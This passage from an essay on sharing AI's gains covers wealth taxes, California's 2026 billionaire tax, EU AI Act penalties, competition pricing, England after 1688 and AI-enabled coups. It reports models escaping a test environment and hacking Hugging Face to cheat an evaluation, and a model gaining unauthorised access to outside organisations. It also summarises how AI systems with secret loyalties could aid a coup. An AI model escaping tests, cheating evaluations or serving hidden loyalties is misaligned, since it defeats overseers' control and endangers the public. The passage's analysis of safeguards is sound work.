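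An agreement between governments could prevent this, so taxing mobile capital still requires bargaining. The government can ignore the owners' objections, but it needs the cooperation of other governments, including some that profit from being tax havens. Today, large countries can punish a small tax haven without harming themselves much. Trammell and Patel fear that in an automated world, the haven could attract so much capital that it outgrew every other country and became too powerful to punish. They hope that AI will make it easier to detect cheating and to commit to punishing it.

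A country acting alone could still base companies' contributions to a universal basic capital fund on their sales within the country, a proposal that Growiec and colleagues mention. A company that moved its data centres abroad would still owe the same amount unless it also gave up its customers in the country. This works best for countries with large markets, and would become less effective if companies no longer needed ordinary consumers.

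### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, the union that proposed it, estimated that it would raise $100 billion, mostly for healthcare. Voters rejected it by 52.8 to 47.2 percent in the count reported in *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (Hwang, 2026). According to the same article, billionaires spent $378 million to defeat it, and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one.

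Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on personal property, business interests and financial investments. Legislators cannot override the ban, so only another popular vote can remove it, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Supporters of the defeated Proposition 40 will therefore have to persuade voters to repeal a ban they have just approved before the state can tax wealth.

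The $378 million campaign cost less than 0.4 percent of the $100 billion at stake, so it was worthwhile for the billionaires if it reduced the tax's chance of passing by even half a percentage point. They also had much less trouble organising than the 100 million people who each lose $3 in the earlier example. Someone with $100 billion would have owed $5 billion, and could sensibly have spent $50 million on the campaign even if nobody else contributed.

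The money may well have decided the result. Polls showed a narrow lead for the tax until support fell by six points in the last two months, and it would have passed if about three in a hundred voters had changed sides. But voters also had good reasons to oppose it. Lost Coast Outpost's *Tax the Rich -- Sometimes* (2026) quotes a political scientist who called the tax's design "an unforced error". Nearly all the revenue would have gone to healthcare, while schools and other services would have suffered if billionaires left and stopped paying income tax. The governor, Gavin Newsom, opposed it, as did Planned Parenthood and the state's largest teachers' union. Voters also faced a confusing set of competing measures.

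On the same ballot, Californians made permanent a higher tax on individual incomes above $371,000, which pays for education. They also rejected Proposition 41, the other measure that billionaires put forward to stop the wealth tax. In Washington state, voters kept a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's voters approved higher rates for high earners. ABC News notes that campaigns in those two states spent far less than the campaigns over California's billionaire tax. Evidently, the rich do not always block taxes on themselves. These results could mean that the rich can defeat a tax when they spend enough, but they could also mean that voters prefer a familiar tax that pays for services they want.

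The difference between taxing income and taxing wealth matters for AI because a founder whose shares rise in value by $10 billion usually owes no income tax on the gain until they sell. California's voters approved a tax on income, which mostly misses such fortunes, and banned a wealth tax that would reach them.

### How the threat of a tax changes a bargain

The threat of a tax can affect what owners offer even if the tax never passes. Suppose the owners have 100 and everyone else has nothing to withhold. Without a deal, the owners keep all 100, so they have no reason to share. Now suppose voters might impose a tax that would take 40 from the owners. Legal costs, owners moving away and lost investment would waste 10 of this, leaving 30 for everyone else. A voluntary transfer would avoid the waste, so both sides can gain from a deal that replaces the tax. The table shows the result if they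 split the 10 saved equally.

| Chance that the tax passes | Owners' fallback | Others' fallback | Surplus | Others' share after a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 96 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 80 | 15 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 100% | 60 | 30 | 10 | 35 |

The others gain mainly because the threat means that, without a deal, the owners would get less and the others would get more. An AI company that considers donating 5 percent of its shares to avoid losing half of them is responding to the same kind of threat.

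California's rules make such bargains easier. Sponsors can withdraw a ballot measure until the state certifies it, and Accounting Today's *Gavin Newsom rushes to sink California billionaire tax before June deadline* says this turns ballot measures into a negotiating tool. LAist's *California unions, hospitals strike deal — but billionaire tax heads to ballot* (2026) reports that hospitals and a healthcare union agreed in June 2026 to withdraw rival measures. Each side had a measure the other wanted withdrawn, and each could withdraw its own by a fixed date.

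The sponsors of the billionaire tax tried to make a similar deal. A day after the measure had enough signatures, they offered to drop it if Newsom supported a 2 percent tax in the legislature instead (San Mateo Daily Journal, *California labor union offers to scale back billionaire tax proposal after pushback*). Newsom refused. His office objected to a "state-only" tax of any size (Accounting Today, *California billionaire tax backers float lower rate in push for deal*).

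If only money mattered, the billionaires as a group should have preferred a guaranteed 2 percent tax to a gamble on a 5 percent one only if they thought the larger tax had more than a 40 percent chance of passing, and the union should have preferred the deal only if it thought the chance was lower than that. Two sides that agreed on the odds would therefore have had little to gain from a deal, apart from avoiding risk, campaign costs and the departure of taxpayers.

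This calculation also leaves out some of the billionaires' reasons to fight. The union could withdraw its own measure, but it could not stop someone else from proposing another wealth tax in two years. Proposition 42 offered much better protection. And the union was negotiating with Newsom, who would not have paid the tax himself. The threat made the billionaires' fallback worse, but Newsom's main concern was the state's budget, and he thought even the smaller tax would harm it.

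Losing the vote has probably weakened the union's position. If a ban like Proposition 42 cuts the chance of a future tax from 50 to 10 percent, the others' share in the table falls from 17.5 to 3.5. The union says it will try again in 2028 if the legislature does not find another way to fund healthcare. That threat still has some value, because the vote was close and the union has brought failed measures back before. Piedmont Exedra's *California unions, hospitals strike deal — but billionaire tax heads to ballot* suggests that this persistence may be why the union has so much leverage.

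A long campaign also gives the owners time to leave. IMI Daily's *California Union Offers to Cut Its Billionaire Tax to 2%, Newsom Refuses* reports that six billionaires had left California by June, five months before the vote. If owners can move themselves and their wealth beyond the government's reach before a tax takes effect, their fallback returns to nearly 100, no matter how many voters support it.

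## How does bargaining compare with regulation and institutional checks?

A tax takes part of what owners earn, while regulation is meant to stop them from earning it in harmful ways. In the rule M + N > P + B, a buyout raises B, and regulation raises P, the expected penalty. A regulator can act without the company's consent and without paying it, but it needs a good chance of catching the company and a penalty larger than what the company earns from the harm.

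### How large must a penalty be?

Because offenders often escape detection, a fine has to be larger than the profit from the offence. If breaking a rule earns a company 100 and the regulator catches one offender in five, a fine of 100 has an expected cost of only 20. The fine would have to reach 500 to remove the expected profit, or 200 if the regulator caught half of offenders.

Under Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion risks a fine of at most €1.5 billion, so a breach worth €2 billion to it would be profitable even if detection were certain. If the chance of detection were one in five,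 the expected fine would be at most €300 million.

Basing the cap on the previous year's turnover also favours companies that grow fast. If the same company triples its sales to €150 billion, a fine that year still cannot exceed €1.5 billion, or 1 percent of its current sales.

Losing access to the European market could cost much more. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a company that ignores the request. The table is based on the assumption that the company makes a profit of €4 billion a year in the EU and would lose all of it while its models were off the market.

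| Sanction | Total cost to the company | Chance of detection needed to make a €2 billion breach unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €1.5 billion | No chance is high enough |
| Fine and six months off the market | €3.5 billion | 57% |
| Fine and one year off the market | €5.5 billion | 36% |
| Fine and two years off the market | €9.5 billion | 21% |

Regulators often impose fines far below the legal maximum. CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) reports that the EU fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million for breaking the Digital Markets Act, its law on large online platforms. The law allows fines of up to 10 percent of turnover, but Apple's was less than 0.2 percent.

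A fine won't deter an actor that expects breaking the rules to put it beyond the regulator's reach. For example, a company that thought it could gain a decisive strategic advantage by skipping a safety test would have little reason to worry about being fined later.

### What has the EU done with these powers?

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The month before, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the models did this to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic also reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

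The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but according to a report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the office found them insufficient and demanded more. The office asked about every case in which a model had escaped, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

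By early December, the European Commission had only asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information and was still assessing their replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, mentions a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

An investigation might fail because the AI Act exempts research. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers testing before a model's release, which is when both incidents happened. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. If the lawyers are right, the Act's expected penalty for this kind of accident is zero, however large the maximum fine.

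Detection is also difficult. The AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) complains that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. But the office can demand access to a model and even its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. A single employee who reports a hidden breach could raise the chance of detection more than dozens of extra inspectors would.

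Four months is too short to judge the law, but a company deciding in December 2026 whether to take a risk had not yet seen the Commission fine anyone for taking a similar one.

### Can competition share the gains?

Regulators can also spread AI's gains by keeping the AI market competitive. Companies competing for customers have to cut their prices, which passes part of the gains to buyers without a tax or donation.

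Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, ask how a company that cares about other people should price AI that can replace workers. They start from a standard rule for a company with no competitors and add a term for its aims:

(price − cost) / price = k / ε

Here ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. A company that cares only about profit has a k of 1. If it would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy as a whole, k is 0.5. A company with a k of zero sells at cost.

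Lehr and Restrepo set ε at 3 and assume that AI does a job for half of what the worker cost, so if the worker cost 100, the AI costs 50. At first, while workers still compete with the AI, the first company charges about 66 and the second about 57.5. Once workers have moved to other jobs, the prices are 75 and 60.

The next table applies their formulas to a job on which buyers used to spend 100 a year in total, and shows who gains in the long run. Buyers gain because they pay less and can buy more. The figures leave out what workers lose while they look for other jobs.

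| Seller of the AI | Price | Sellers' total profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company that cares only about profit | 75 | 59 | 39 |
| One company with a k of 0.5 | 60 | 46 | 89 |
| Two competitors that care only about profit | 60 | 46 | 89 |
| Companies that sell at cost | 50 | 0 | 150 |

Lowering the price from 75 to 60 costs the single company 13 and gives buyers 50. The first part of that cut, from 75 to 70, costs the company only about 1 and gives buyers 13, because higher sales make up for most of the lost margin. This is better support for the idea that sharing costs the powerful little than anything in the record of billionaires' charity. Yet one equally efficient competitor lowers the price as far as the company's goodwill does, and the public does not have to trust anybody's motives.

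Some companies may also want to avoid disrupting people's jobs. Lehr and Restrepo calculate, for 525 American occupations, that a company with this additional aim would initially charge about 33 percent above cost for AI that replaces low-paid workers and 15 percent above cost for AI that replaces high-paid ones. Both markups approach 20 percent as workers find other jobs.

Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a dominant AI company usually does the most good for society by not exploiting its market power. They argue that taxing AI to protect workers would be a mistake in such a market, because a monopolist already keeps the price too high. Restrepo sits on an outside council that advises Anthropic on economics, though following the paper's conclusion would cost such a company money. A more important limitation is that the model assumes displaced workers can find other work, which they couldn't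 under full automation.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, supports competition policy for political reasons as well. He imagines an AI company so dominant that it could punish a country by cutting off services its economy depends on, much as a general strike would. A government with several suppliers could turn to another. He presents this threat as part of an unlikely but catastrophic scenario in which a few companies in the United States and China come to control much of the world economy.

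### When competition fails or does harm

Carvalho fears such concentration because advanced AI may require enormous investment and secret knowledge, and because companies can sell it worldwide without building anything in the countries they sell to. The pricing example shows how high fixed costs limit competition. Suppose each company must also spend 20 a year on research to keep up with the best models. Before that expense, a single company would make 59, while two would make 23 each, just enough to cover it. Three would make only about 12 each, so at least one would have to leave the market.

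Breaking up the leading company would therefore not keep prices low for long. A regulator could instead limit the company's prices, as many governments do with electricity networks. But the regulator would have to know what the research costs, and the company has a strong incentive to exaggerate the cost.

Competition also rewards haste. In Bova and colleagues' model, the risk of disaster rises with the number of companies in the race. EU officials have warned that fierce competition is already leading companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Lehr and Restrepo deliberately leave such dangers out, so their case for cheap and widely available AI applies only to safe systems.

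A government can encourage companies to compete on price while holding all of them to the same safety standard, much as the Montreal Protocol limited every major producer of CFCs at once. Companies that tried to set a shared standard themselves might break competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to limit production.

### England after 1688

Institutional checks can make a ruler's promises believable, which fines and competition cannot do. The best-known historical argument for this is Douglass North and Barry Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). England's Stuart kings often forced wealthy subjects to lend them money and then repaid it late or not at all. In 1672, Charles II stopped most payments to the bankers who had lent to him. This was a clear case of the commitment problem, since no court could make the king pay.

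In 1688, James II fled after his opponents invited William of Orange to invade. Parliament gave the throne to William and his wife Mary and took firm control of taxation. The new rulers could not suspend laws on their own authority, and from 1701 the monarch could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament had also shown that it could replace a king, and many of the government's creditors had influence there.

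Limits on a powerful actor can also benefit that actor. The English government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its new long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent in the 1730s, and at the lower rate the same yearly interest payment supports almost five times as much debt. North and Weingast argue that the Crown could borrow more because it had less power to break its promises.

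*Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh, 2006) finds that interest rates on British government debt stayed high and unstable for about four decades after 1688, partly because of wars, and moved together with Dutch rates. If new institutions had reassured lenders by themselves, rates should have fallen sooner. This weakens the claim that one constitutional change made the government trustworthy, but not the idea that lenders came to trust it as Parliament kept paying year after year. Parties bargaining over transformative AI may not have 40 years to build such a record.

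The settlement also protected some people far better than others. Parliament represented landowners and merchants, and later passed the enclosure acts that took common land from villagers. An institutional check makes promises believable to the people who can use it, so the public would gain little from an arrangement that protected only an AI company's investors or a government's allies.

### Stopping a small group from seizing power

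Institutional checks depend on people refusing to cooperate with a ruler who breaks the rules. The Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the soldiers, officials and engineers whose help a coup needs today.

Suppose a plot needs 50 people and each has a 95 percent chance of going along with it and keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 do is about 8 percent. If AI systems replace 45 of them, the chance rises to 77 percent.

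Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly order the military to use AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could secretly train models to serve his interests, and those models might later help build others with the same hidden loyalty. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or manipulate the public.

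Their proposals are meant to make refusal possible again. Companies would train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone take power illegitimately. Independent experts would examine models for hidden loyalties, and strict security would prevent even senior staff from secretly changing a model. Governments would buy AI from several suppliers, so that one corrupted system could not control the whole army. Legislatures, courts and other institutions would have access to powerful AI, so that the executive could not easily outwit them.

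Some of these measures conflict with other safety aims. For example, giving more institutions access to dangerous capabilities makes a monopoly of power less likely but creates more opportunities for theft and misuse. Nobody can yet reliably detect hidden loyalties in a model. The safeguards would also limit the power of some of the people who would have to adopt them, including the heads of governments and AI companies. As with other early deals, these leaders are more likely to agree while nobody knows who will win.

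### Who influences the regulators?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because they can shape it to keep out competitors. A safety rule that costs every AI company €10 million a year would take half the turnover of a start-up with €20 million, but only 0.02% of the turnover of a company with €50 billion. The large company might therefore support the rule even if it did nothing for safety.

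Companies can capture a regulator without bribing anyone, because the regulator needs technical knowledge that is mostly found inside the companies, and some of its staff hope to work there later. A regulatory unit of 40 people may have to rely on what companies tell it.

Companies can also try to choose the politicians who write the rules. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. A new rule that reduced the value of a $1.75 trillion company by 1 percent would cost its owners $17.5 billion, about 140 times what the fund raised. As with California's billionaire tax, even a small effect on the rule's chance of passing would justify the spending.

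But AI companies do not all want the same rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Political spending does not always succeed, either. Uuk notes that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, partly because, according to surveys, voters were concerned about AI and data centres.

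Even lawmakers who resist this pressure often move slowly. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but could not fine the providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Governments have since postponed some of the Act's other rules, partly because they fear that regulation will make European companies less competitive.

A regulator also has power only within its jurisdiction. If obeying a European rule would cost a company €5 billion a year and its European profit is €4 billion, it may prefer to leave. Europeans would then lose the company's products but still face any danger from models it runs elsewhere. An international agreement would prevent this, and EU officials are seeking one, but Uuk reports that the Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI, arguing that it would hold back innovation.

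### Does bargaining replace these checks or depend on them?

Bargaining has several advantages over regulation. The parties can reach an agreement in weeks and adapt it to a particular model, while a law may take years and apply the same rule to very different companies. Anthropic's talks with the American government over cybersecurity safeguards, for example, took a few weeks. Great powers have no regulator above them, so a treaty between them has to begin as a bargain. If companies can capture regulators, negotiating openly with the companies may achieve more than rules they have quietly written themselves.

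But without its power to restrict Anthropic's models, the government would have had much less to offer in return for the safeguards. Most bargains within a country depend on law in a similar way. The law determines what each side can do without an agreement, and courts enforce any agreement the sides reach.

The EU's AI Act combines bargaining with regulation. Under Article 93, the AI Office can hold talks with a company before requesting changes. If the company offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Suppose a safeguard would cost the company €200 million, while a full investigation would cost it an expected €600 million in fines and legal expenses. The company saves €400 million by offering the safeguard, and the Commission gets it sooner than it would through an investigation. If the Commission had no power to investigate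 or fine, the company would save €200 million by offering nothing.

When a regulator bargains with a powerful actor, the people affected by the risk don't take part, so a regulator who wants a quick success might accept a weak promise. Publishing the commitments and letting outsiders challenge them in court would help, but would also slow agreements.

Institutions do not always come before bargains. England's settlement was partly a bargain, in which Parliament offered William and Mary the throne together with a declaration of its rights. Parliament could hold later monarchs to those terms largely because those monarchs needed taxes to fight wars. A government that earned its income from its own AI systems would not need taxes.
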